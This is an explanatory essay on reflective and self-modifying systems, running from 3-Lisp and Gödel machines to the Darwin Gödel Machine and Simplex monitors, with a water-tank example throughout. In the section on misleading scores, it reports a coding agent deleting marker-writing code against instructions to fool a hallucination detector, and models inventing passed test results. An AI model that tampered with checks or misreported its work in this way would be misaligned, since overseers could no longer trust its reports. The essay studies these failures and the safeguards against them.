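Programs in the Lisp family of languages are lists, the same kind of structure they process, so a Lisp program can take apart another program or build a new one. But Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, observed that no high-level language let a program examine and change its interpreter, the program that runs it. He designed one that did, called 3-Lisp.

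In principle, an interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs each 3-Lisp program, another interpreter runs the first, and so on without end. *3-lisp*, an online account with working code, explains that a program can call special functions that run one level above their caller. Such a function receives the expression in progress and two descriptions of the interpreter's state. The environment lists what each name currently stands for, and the continuation records what remains to be done with the result. The function can inspect and change these, then let the computation resume.

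If the thermometer sent no reading, an ordinary program running the tank's rule would typically stop with an error when it reached 2y. In this language, a function one level up could find from the environment that y has no value, and from the continuation that the result was about to go to the heater. It could then supply the last good reading, or switch the heater off and call the operator.

The tower is infinite only as a description. Almost every level would just do standard interpretation, so the machine can leave a level out until a program sends a function to it.

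Smith's main requirement is that a system's self-description must affect its behavior. Any general-purpose computer can simulate itself, but the simulation needn't change what the computer does. He compares this to a canoeist who capsizes, works out that he should have leaned downstream, and then capsizes the same way again. The system's behavior must also inform its self-description. The canoeist would learn nothing if he couldn't remember what he was doing just before he fell in.

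Smith also describes the limits of reflection. A 3-Lisp program can inspect what it was doing a moment earlier, but never what it is doing at that instant. To inspect part of its background, it must rely on a new background. It also describes itself using a particular theory, and another theory might not include environments at all. Smith concludes that reflection never gives an "utterly objective vantage point". Unlike Rickles's argument, his comes with a working system in which you can see exactly what stays out of view at each step.

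The description also covers only the language, not the computer running it. Smith ran 3-Lisp on a PDP-10 computer, and he notes that this didn't make the PDP-10 reflective. If a cosmic ray changed a gain from 2 to 6, a program could read the 6, but no level of the tower would contain the reason for the change.

A less obvious limit concerns the algorithm's theoretical basis. Smith had 3-Lisp working within a few weeks in 1981, then spent the rest of the year working out why it was the way it was. He came to think that a program often doesn't contain the principles behind its design. That is certainly true of the tank's rule. A program that inspects u = 4r − 2y will find the numbers 4 and 2, but not the assumption that a larger command means more heat. To question that assumption, it would need a record of the designer's reasoning or a way to reconstruct it.

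3-Lisp couldn't have held such a record as a set of beliefs. Smith points out that its programs can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, but can't state that x is 3. For this reason, he regarded the language as a step towards fuller reflection.

### A circuit that used more than logic

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit. Such an algorithm repeatedly tests a population of designs and breeds new ones from the best, with random changes. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the experiment in detail.

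The hardware was 100 cells in the corner of a reconfigurable chip. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and which neighbours it connected to. The circuit had no clock or other timing parts, and each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeated. Many people told Thompson the task was impossible.

Thompson loaded each of 50 designs onto the real chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. No design in the first generation could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, the output was changing in ways that he says would look absurd to a digital designer, and by about generation 4,100 it was clean. The run took two to three weeks.

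A digital designer treats each cell as a logic gate whose output is 0 or 1. Physically, the cell is a group of transistors that amplify so strongly that their output is usually at one extreme or the other. The evolved circuit relied on whatever the transistors did, including their behaviour between the extremes.

Thompson then traced the wires and found that only about half of the circuit had any path to the output. A program fixed cells at constant values to test which ones mattered. Fixing some of the cells with no path to the output made performance worse. Thompson suggests that these cells acted on their immediate neighbours through some very local physical effect, outside the normal wires.

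If "software" means the 1,800 bits read as a logic diagram, the argument's first premise is false for this circuit. In that diagram, the unconnected cells cannot affect the output, yet the circuit needed them.

Nothing in the circuit represented these effects. The algorithm kept designs that scored well, and it could select for physical effects only because Thompson tested the designs on a physical chip. In a simulator that modelled only logic, the unconnected cells would have had no effect, so no design could have gained from them. Exposure to physical effects isn't always a benefit, because it also allows flipped bits and electrical noise.

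### Gödel's theorems and the mind

Some philosophers believe that human minds can escape from systems in a way no machine can. Their argument rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules so explicit that a program could check every proof. The theorem concerns any formal system F that can handle basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to represent statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be about proofs. He then constructed a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G".

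Suppose F proves G. F can check proofs by arithmetic, so it would also prove that a proof of G exists. That is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true because it states that F doesn't prove it. Gödel's second theorem adds that F, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency.

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that minds aren't machines. A machine that proves theorems by fixed rules corresponds to some formal system, and Lucas claimed that for any such machine he could find a statement, G, that the machine can't prove but he can see to be true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that if mathematicians knew that a particular algorithm captured all their reliable methods, they would trust it and therefore accept its G,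 which the algorithm can't prove. He inferred that mathematical understanding isn't computation.

Hilary Putnam published what is probably the most damaging objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. A person can see only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To assert G by itself, Lucas would have to know that F is consistent, and he has no way of knowing that for a system as complicated as a human mind. Even experts get this wrong with much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, spent years building a system for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

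Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their errors, so the argument should concern what they could in principle establish beyond doubt. But the dispute is about whether any algorithm could establish all of that too. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that a mind might be a machine without being able to discover which machine it is, a possibility that Gödel's theorems leave open.

People also have similar blind spots. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but anyone else can see that it's true and say so. Rickles also disputes Lucas's assumption that a conscious being can consider itself as a whole.

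Hofstadter considered what happens if you keep stepping outside the system. If you add G to F as a new axiom, the larger system has its own unprovable statement. A program can repeat this step as well as a person can. Continuing past every finite number of repetitions requires increasingly complicated names for the infinite stages, and no single mechanical method supplies all the names. Hofstadter expects people to run out of ingenuity eventually too.

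Even if Lucas were right, it would matter little for the tank. An operator who checks the water with a second thermometer doesn't need to be better than the controller at proving theorems. Gödel's second theorem and the related Löb's theorem could matter to a system that required a formal proof that its own reasoning is sound. Whiteley's sentence is also a useful comparison, because it shows that a question one speaker can't settle may be easy for another who is no cleverer but is in a different position.

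### The regress of monitors

A designer who accepts this might add a program to evaluate the tank's algorithm. That program may have faults too, so it needs a monitor, and that monitor needs another. The monitoring level above an adaptation loop is the first in such a series.

*Know thyself*, by Tomforde, Hähner and colleagues, proposes a three-layer design that shows the problem clearly. A reaction layer controls the plant, an adaptation layer adjusts it to new situations, and a reflection layer decides whether to change the parameters, algorithms or structure of the other two. The paper acknowledges that reflection can sometimes make performance worse, so the reflection layer has to estimate the gains and risks of each change. No layer above it checks those estimates, and a layer added to check them would itself be unchecked.

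A fallible monitor can catch faults even if nothing else has checked it, so this problem is not fatal. Suppose the tank has a 1 per cent chance of developing a fault in a year, and one fault in five is in the thermometer that every monitor reads. Each monitor independently catches 90 per cent of the other faults and none of the thermometer faults.

| Checks on the tank | Chance of an undetected fault in a year |
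|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One monitor | 0.28% |
| Two monitors | 0.208% |
| Any number of monitors | Always more than 0.2% |
| One monitor, and an operator with a separate thermometer who catches half of all faults | 0.14% |

The first monitor is well worth having, but the second adds little. A rather careless operator with a separate thermometer does better than an endless tower of programs, because no number of programs can correct an error in a reading they all share. 3-Lisp's tower would have the same weakness if it controlled the tank, because each level reveals more about the computation without adding another measurement of the water.

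In practice, designers often end the series with a simple device. On the tank, this could be a thermal fuse, a strip of metal that melts at 90 degrees and cuts the power. It can fail, but not because of a mistake in the program or a faulty thermometer. It also doesn't depend on identifying why the water is too hot.

A similar regress arises in reasoning. In a dialogue Lewis Carroll wrote in 1895, which Hofstadter reprints, a tortoise refuses to draw an obvious conclusion until Achilles writes down the rule that permits it. The tortoise then demands a rule that permits the use of that rule, and so on. Written rules alone never get the tortoise to the conclusion. At some point a reasoner has to draw it without asking for another rule, just as a control system has to simply run at some level.

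### What a human operator adds

A human operator is also fallible. The ground controllers of X-15-3 kept reassuring the pilot despite having signs that something was wrong. Someone could monitor the operator, but that person would be fallible too, so the regress would continue. Tomforde and colleagues give people a more modest role, as additional sources of knowledge. Their design includes a collaboration layer that lets the system ask specific questions of other systems and, in some applications, of humans.

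People also do work in these systems that is easy to overlook. Tomforde and colleagues describe an earlier project in which cars learned models of their own abilities and used a network of reflective processes to choose between strategies, but somebody still had to organise the network by hand for each application.

Thompson's experiment shows how a different kind of observation can help. His program fixed cells one at a time and tested the circuit after each change. For some cells in the top left corner, the loss of performance was too small for the test to detect, so the program would fix them all, and by then the damage was noticeable. Thompson stepped in and watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes in the output, which he knew how to interpret.

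An operator who sees only the controller's display lacks that advantage, because they are relying on the same thermometer as the software. In the table's example, they would be just another monitor, and the chance of an undetected fault would stay above 0.2 per cent however attentive they were. An operator is useful as a judge when they can see the missing lid, feel the pipe or remember that someone turned on the cooling coil.

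Questions about the goal are different because the operator has the right, within their authority, to choose it. If the program asks whether the water should be at 30 degrees or 25, the operator's answer settles the matter, and someone better informed can't overturn it. The regress therefore stops there, even though operators make mistakes. If an operator types 52 instead of 25, the program has good reason to ask whether they meant it. Once they confirm the number, another monitor can check whether 52 degrees is safe, but not whether it's what the operator wants.

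## Checking that a revision is an improvement

An operator can decide that the water should be at 30 degrees, but it is a question of fact whether a new rule will hold it there better than the old one. A system that rewrites its own rule therefore needs a way to check. It can require a proof before making the change, test the new rule and compare scores, or run the new rule with a simpler controller ready to take over.

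### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary method, such as the tank's rule u = 4r − 2y. The other searches for proofs. The program also contains the axioms from which every proof must start:

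- how each instruction changes the computer's memory
- the text of the initial program itself
- what the designer knows about the environment, such as the tank's equation
- the utility function, for example the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life, with the cost of computing taken into account
- the usual axioms of arithmetic, logic and probability

The machine then works as follows:

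1. The searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs, and gives more running time to those it initially rates as more probable. Each line of a proof has to be an axiom, follow from earlier lines, or record something the machine has just read from its own memory, such as a sensor reading.
2. The small program also proposes some new code.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof is the target theorem, which states that switching to the new code at a given time has higher expected utility than not switching.
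4. If it is, and that time has not yet passed, the machine runs the new code. This code can overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Any rewrite the machine makes is optimal in the sense that it is better than waiting for the searcher's next one. A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching, so the value of not switching includes whatever it would find later. Suppose a new rule would save 100 euros of electricity over the tank's remaining life, but adopting it would end the search. If another day of searching would find a rule that saves 150 euros, not switching is worth almost 150 euros, and the target theorem for the first rule is false.

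This holds relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher, and only if the axioms are consistent. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove with the time and memory it has. Some proofs should be easy. For example, doubling the speed of part of the searcher is almost certainly worth the brief time it takes, whatever the exact rewards. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. An extra tool, for instance, may help one language model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained.

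The axioms about the plant are another weak point. If they state that b is 0.5 and someone has crossed the wires, the machine can validly prove that a larger gain will bring the water closer to its target, even though it will make things worse. If the axioms also treat the tank's equation as exact, the first reading that doesn't fit the equation will contradict them. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then "prove" that any rewrite is beneficial. A designer can avoid both problems by writing axioms that allow for noise and for either sign of b, and the machine could then work out the direction from its readings. But the designer has to realise that the direction is in doubt.

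### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Proof runs into a deeper difficulty when the new code will go on to rewrite itself. Suppose program A makes a change only if its axioms and rules of inference, together called T, prove that the change is safe. A considers handing the tank over to B, a faster program that uses the same T and the same policy. A can't work out in advance every change that B will make, since that would mean doing all of B's work itself. It needs a general argument:

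1. B will make only changes that T proves to be safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every change that B makes will be safe.

A has to carry out this argument within T, but T can't prove the second step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent system T strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that it already proves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem this creates for self-modifying systems in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

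To see why Löb's theorem is true, let S be the statement "the new rule will keep the water below 60 degrees", and suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Gödel's method for making statements refer to their own provability gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S".

1. Suppose T proves L. Proofs can be checked by arithmetic, so T also proves that T proves L. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of S.
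2. T is strong enough to formalise step 1, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves S, then S". Joining the two gives "if T proves L, then S", which is L. So T proves L.
4. By step 1, T therefore proves S.

The argument works for any statement S, including the statement that the rule will let the water boil. So a T that could prove its own reliability for every statement would prove every statement, true or false. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which S is "0 = 1".

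Schmidhuber writes that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all the later self-modifications that the present one affects, but Löb's theorem limits which proofs the machine can find. The machine can still approve a faster subroutine that always gives the same answers as the old one, because that proof doesn't need the assumption that everything provable in T is true.

One partial remedy is to give each successor a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A program that reasons with T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, but the tenth successor uses T₀, and the series has no weaker system.

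Another remedy is to replace certainty with probability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reflection, a 2013 proposal by Paul Christiano and others, as a partial way around the obstacle. The paper's own construction requires a system to trust its successor only approximately and only for a limited period.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility, without requiring proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to their reasoning. It examines when such an agent would see no benefit in altering its own later choices. In the simplest case, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, which gives a response to every possible observation. Any policy that includes a self-modification leads to the same outward behaviour as some policy without one, so if rewards depend only on behaviour,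 the agent can't gain anything by modifying itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a realistic agent can't plan every response in advance, and one that did would have no later decisions to trust. Their first result for agents that choose one response at a time requires what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's own decisions fit together well. They describe the results as mathematical sketches. The agent also calculates expected utilities from its own beliefs, so it could satisfy the theorem and still be wrong about the plant.

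### No gate is both safe and complete

Proofs and tests both serve as gates, which are programs that accept or reject a proposed revision. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that if revisions can be arbitrary programs, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

On the tank, a revision that defeats the gate could contain a copy of the gate's code and run it on the revision's own code. If the answer is "accept", the revision turns the heater to full power and leaves it there. If the answer is "reject", it follows an excellent control rule. The gate's decision is wrong in both cases. Moser and colleagues show that adding randomness doesn't help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. It also doesn't help to require only that the system find one improvement whenever a list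 of proposals contains any.

The theorem rules out only a gate that accepts every improvement and rejects every bad revision. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad revision, and a Gödel machine with true axioms comes close to this safety by rejecting any revision it can't prove is an improvement, even if it is one.

A perfect gate is possible for a narrower question. If every test has a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, a program can run each proposal and correctly identify those that raise the score within the limit. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of revisions in which this limited score rises with each revision while the true score falls. On the tank, the test might last 24 hours, and each revision might follow the target a little more closely while wearing out the heater a little faster.

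### Testing instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It works on coding agents, each made up of a language model and the Python code around it. This code contains the model's instructions and tools and sets the order of its steps. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

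In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

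The agents could rewrite their own code, but not the language model, the tests, or the procedure for choosing parents. The experiment used SWE-bench, a set of repairs to existing Python software, and Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent could edit parts of a file instead of overwriting all of it. It also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them.

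| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same language model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, switched to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The improvements carried over to other language models and other tasks, so the agents hadn't merely learned the quirks of one test. But the benefit varied, and the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

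Two control runs tested which parts of the design mattered. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, so the part that writes improvements never improved. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, and one bad modification made later progress harder. The full system did better than either on both benchmarks. Its best SWE-bench agent descended from versions that had scored worse than their parents, so a gate that accepted only immediate gains would have rejected those ancestors.

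Later systems make more of this process editable. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can rewrite the procedure for proposing improvements, which the earlier system kept fixed. The agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. Their gains on Polyglot were similar to the earlier system's, although the new system wasn't designed specifically for coding. They also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and the improvement procedure developed on those two tasks then helped with grading Olympiad-level mathematics. The language models and tests remained fixed, and so did the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments. The paper states that the results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

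The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, so a promising agent can rate well despite a poor score of its own. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the value has to be estimated from tests. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as the first of its kind, changes its own tools while working on a task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but that no study has shown reliably accelerating improvement.

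AI companies also use AI to build the next language models. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. "Led" meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction while people supervised. That month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks.

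### How a score can mislead

The highest score among many candidates exaggerates how good that candidate is. If 80 agents can each solve 30 per cent of all tasks, and each is tested on its own random set of 50, the best score will typically be about 45 per cent by chance alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot fit this pattern. The winner solved 38 per cent of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, whereas the first agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Zhang and colleagues found this difference by retesting the winner on the full benchmark.

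A revision can also raise the score by interfering with the measurement. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from inventing the results of tools it hadn't used. For example, it sometimes reported that all the software tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The agent's code wrote markers whenever the model used a tool, and the scoring program counted an invented result if the same markers appeared in the model's own text. The highest possible score was 2.

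One agent reached a score of 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but the model was still inventing results. The agent had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the scoring program could no longer recognise an invention. The scoring code was hidden from these agents, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it.

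Even a fair test is evidence only about conditions like those tested. Suppose a new controller runs the tank for 100 randomly chosen days without a failure. A controller that fails on 3 per cent of days, or about 11 times a year, would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing that test. Testing for more days would reduce the uncertainty, but only if future days resemble the ones tested. If the lid was never left off during the test, the results won't show how the controller behaves with the lid off, however many days it ran successfully.

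A designer can add a test with the lid off, but only if they think of it. Proofs also depend on foresight. A proof can cover infinitely many situations, including ones nobody has tried, as long as its axioms hold in them. A test needs no axioms about the plant, and a test on the real plant can reveal effects that nobody thought to include in the axioms. But running an untested controller on a real plant is risky.

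### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture limits that risk. Lui Sha presented it in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program that they can't verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not change, add or delete any items. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The answer is always correct, however many bugs the fast program has.

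A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether the command is right. Sha instead checks whether the plant would still be recoverable after the command. If it would, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. The architecture therefore has an untrusted controller, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

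On the tank, suppose the water must never be more than 60 degrees above the surrounding air. The highest heater command is 300, the trusted controller simply switches the heater off, and the monitor checks the water every six minutes, or 0.1 hours. The tank's equation is still

dy/dt = −y + 0.5u

At full power, the water would approach 150 degrees if nothing stopped it and if it didn't boil first. Starting from temperature y, after six minutes it reaches

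150 − (150 − y)e^(−0.1)

For this to be no more than 60, y can be at most 150 − 90e^(0.1), or about 50.5, which is the switching boundary. Below 50.5 degrees, the monitor can allow any command from the untrusted controller until the next check, because the heater can't heat the water past 60 in that time, and switching it off then will cool the water. Above 50.5, the monitor switches the heater off.

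The monitor can be less strict if it also looks at the proposed command. At 55 degrees, full power would heat the water to 64 by the next check, so the monitor rejects it. A command of 100 would let the water cool slightly, so the monitor allows it.

The flight controls of the Boeing 777, as Sha describes them, follow the same principle. The normal controller is complex new software. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

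Simplex suits a self-modifying system because nobody has to verify each revision. The safety argument doesn't depend on what the untrusted controller does, so it still holds however often the controller is rewritten. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) similarly notes that autonomous systems often use Simplex because AI-based controllers for complex systems are hard to verify. The untrusted part can also be a person. Sha's example is a hospital pump that gives a patient more painkiller at the press of a button. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

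The monitor and the trusted controller do need verification. Sha requires that faults in the untrusted software can't corrupt them, that they always run on time, and that they work correctly despite every fault the designers have planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes either one leaves the plant unprotected. The agent that removed the markers could edit part of the detector's code, which shows why the first requirement matters for software that rewrites itself.

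### When the boundary is in the wrong place

The 50.5-degree figure comes from the tank's equation, which assumes that the water starts to cool as soon as the heater goes off. Suppose the element is instead the heavy block that lags twenty minutes behind its command. The untrusted controller heats the tank from cold at full power. At one check the water is just below 50.5 degrees, so the monitor lets the controller continue. At the next check the water is at about 59 degrees, and the monitor switches the heater off. Although the monitor and the trusted controller have both worked as designed, the block is still hot, and the water goes on warming for about a quarter of an hour, to about 67 degrees.

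If the designer had included the block in the model, the boundary would have been about 36 degrees, low enough to be safe even with the block at its hottest. This would have left the untrusted controller only about 6 degrees above its target of 30. A monitor that also estimated the block's temperature from recent commands could allow more.

A faulty thermometer causes a similar failure. If it reads 20 degrees too low, a reading of 50.5 means the water is at 70.5, and another six minutes at full power would take it to about 78. Crossed wires on a thermoelectric element would do less harm here, because switching the element off stops the heating whichever way the current flows. But if the trusted controller were the feedback rule u = 4r − 2y, crossed wires would make it heat water that was already too hot. The simplest recovery action is often best because it depends on the fewest assumptions,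 though an aircraft has no equivalent of switching off the heater.

*Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes several versions of Simplex that tolerate some errors in the model. The trusted controller in L1-Simplex is adaptive, so it can estimate and compensate for errors in a linear model. RSimplex extends this to nonlinear errors, and Net-Simplex allows for network delays. L1-Simplex and Net-Simplex work only within known bounds, so someone still has to judge how wrong the model could be or how long the delay could last.

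It is better to use different algorithms or sensors than to add copies of the same program, because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, copies share the same design faults. A second thermometer would protect the tank from a fault in the first, but not from the heavy block, because both would correctly read 50.5 when the monitor made its mistake.

Containment also doesn't show that the new rule is an improvement. A rule that held the water at 25 degrees instead of 30 could run for years without coming near the boundary. The monitor makes it safer to test a revision on the real plant, but the test still has to show that the revision is better. The boundary can become out of date even if the software doesn't change. A technician who replaced the heating element with a heavier one would know that it stayed hot for longer, but the monitor receives only the water temperature.

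## Recognising and reporting missing knowledge

The technician who fitted the heavier heating element could tell the system about it, or the system could ask. To ask, the system has to recognise that it lacks information. Its readings don't reliably show this, because quite different problems can produce the same readings and some missing facts don't affect the readings at all.

### Four conditions that can look alike

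Suppose a program predicts each thermometer reading from the reading six minutes earlier, using the tank's usual model, dy/dt = −y + 0.5u. The table shows how accurate its predictions are in four conditions.

| Condition | Example on the tank | What the prediction errors look like | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Small random bursts of colder water | Scattered around zero with no pattern | Nothing |
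| Wrong parameter | The lid is off, so a is 1.5 instead of 1 | With the water settled at 24 degrees, each reading is about 1.1 degrees below the prediction | A better estimate of a |
| Wrong structural assumption | The heater is a heavy block that lags by twenty minutes | After the command jumps from 0 to 60, successive readings are 2.5, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees below the prediction | A second equation |
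| A fact that no sensor reports | The water contains a new chemical that must not exceed 60 degrees | The same as for noise | The fact itself |

The chemical differs from the other examples because the program's predictions stay accurate. Suppose the tank can safely reach 75 degrees when it holds only water, and the program heats it to 70 every Sunday to kill bacteria. On Friday a worker adds the chemical, which warms and cools exactly as water does. On Sunday the tank reaches 70 degrees on schedule, as the program predicted, and the heat ruins the batch.

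A knowledge shortfall is domain knowledge that the system lacks, needs to choose well, and can't get by adjusting parameters. The missing facts about the block and the chemical are both shortfalls. A program that searches for new equations might discover the block's lag without help, but only a person or a new sensor can supply the fact about the chemical.

Short records make the conditions harder to tell apart. Three cold readings in a row could mean an open lid or a slow heater, but noise alone produces them one time in eight.

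### Testing the prediction errors

If a model has captured everything predictable about the plant, its errors can't be used to predict one another. Engineers call such a sequence white noise. Landau and colleagues describe a standard test for it. The program first subtracts the average error, then calculates how strongly errors i readings apart go together:

R(i) = Σ ε(t)ε(t − i) / Σ ε(t)²

For white noise, R(i) should be close to zero for every i from 1 upwards. With N readings, it varies by chance around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, so 95 per cent of values fall within 1.96/√N of zero. For 400 readings, or 40 hours on the tank, that limit is 0.098. A correlation outside the limit is suspect at the 5 per cent level.

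The 5 per cent applies to each value of i separately, so a program that checks 20 values has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if the model is perfect. Landau and colleagues point out that real errors are never perfectly white, partly because engineers prefer simple models. They suggest 0.15 as a basic practical limit.

A correlation beyond the limit doesn't prove that the model's structure is wrong, because a draught that lasts an hour also makes successive errors similar. A related test compares the errors with the model's predicted outputs, which depend on the heater command. Errors caused by the block follow the command, but errors caused by a draught follow it only if the draught influences the command. In a running feedback loop it does, because the controller turns up the heater when the water cools. The program would then need to add its own small test signal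 and check whether the errors follow it.

If the errors do follow the command, the program can re-estimate a and b. If the pattern then disappears, a parameter was probably wrong, but if it remains for all values of a and b, the model's structure is probably wrong.

The whiteness test can miss three of the table's problems. With the lid off and the water settled, the error is nearly constant, so subtracting the average removes it. The program therefore also has to check the average. The test may miss the block if the target never changes, because the command then hardly moves. For this reason, Landau and colleagues recommend validating a model on a second set of data with different inputs. No version of the test detects the chemical.

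### Unfamiliar readings and disagreeing models

Novelty detection compares present data with past data instead of with a prediction. The heating-network monitor did this by measuring how far eight numbers lay from their values on 35 acceptable days. If the tank has always run between 20 and 40 degrees, a first reading of 70 is a reason for caution even if the model predicted it, because nobody has checked the model at that temperature. But after a year of Sunday cleaning cycles at 70 degrees, the detector won't react to that reading on the day the chemical is in the tank. It will also flag harmless novelties, as the heating-network monitor did.

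A controller can also fit several models to the same data and check where their predictions disagree. After a night at 30 degrees with a command of 60, a model with a = 1 and b = 0.5 and one with a = 2 and b = 1 fit the data equally well. If the command doubles to 120, the first model predicts a rise of 2.9 degrees in the next six minutes and the second predicts 5.4. The disagreement shows that the data were inadequate and that doubling the command would distinguish the two models.

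Agreement between the models is less informative, because they may share a mistake. Neither model includes a heating block or a term for what is in the water. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar weakness in a language model that planned a robot's actions. The researchers gave it the same problem 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted its answers. In some scenarios it never chose the right action, so this method gave that action a probability of zero.

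### Asking when more than one option remains

Ren and colleagues' own system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The set contains the right answer with a probability that the user chooses in advance. Take an instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter:

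1. A language model receives a text description of the scene and proposes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each letter a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability exceeds a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose. If the right choice is E, the person supplies the action.

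The threshold comes from 400 example scenarios for which people have marked the right option. For each example, the program calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. For a success rate of 85 per cent, it sorts the scores and takes the 341st smallest. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

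The reasoning behind the guarantee is simple. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 possible places in the ranking. The chance that it falls in the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85 per cent, and in those cases the right option is in the set. (Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)

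This works even when the language model's probabilities are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the system still reached its target, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of scenarios instead of 67.

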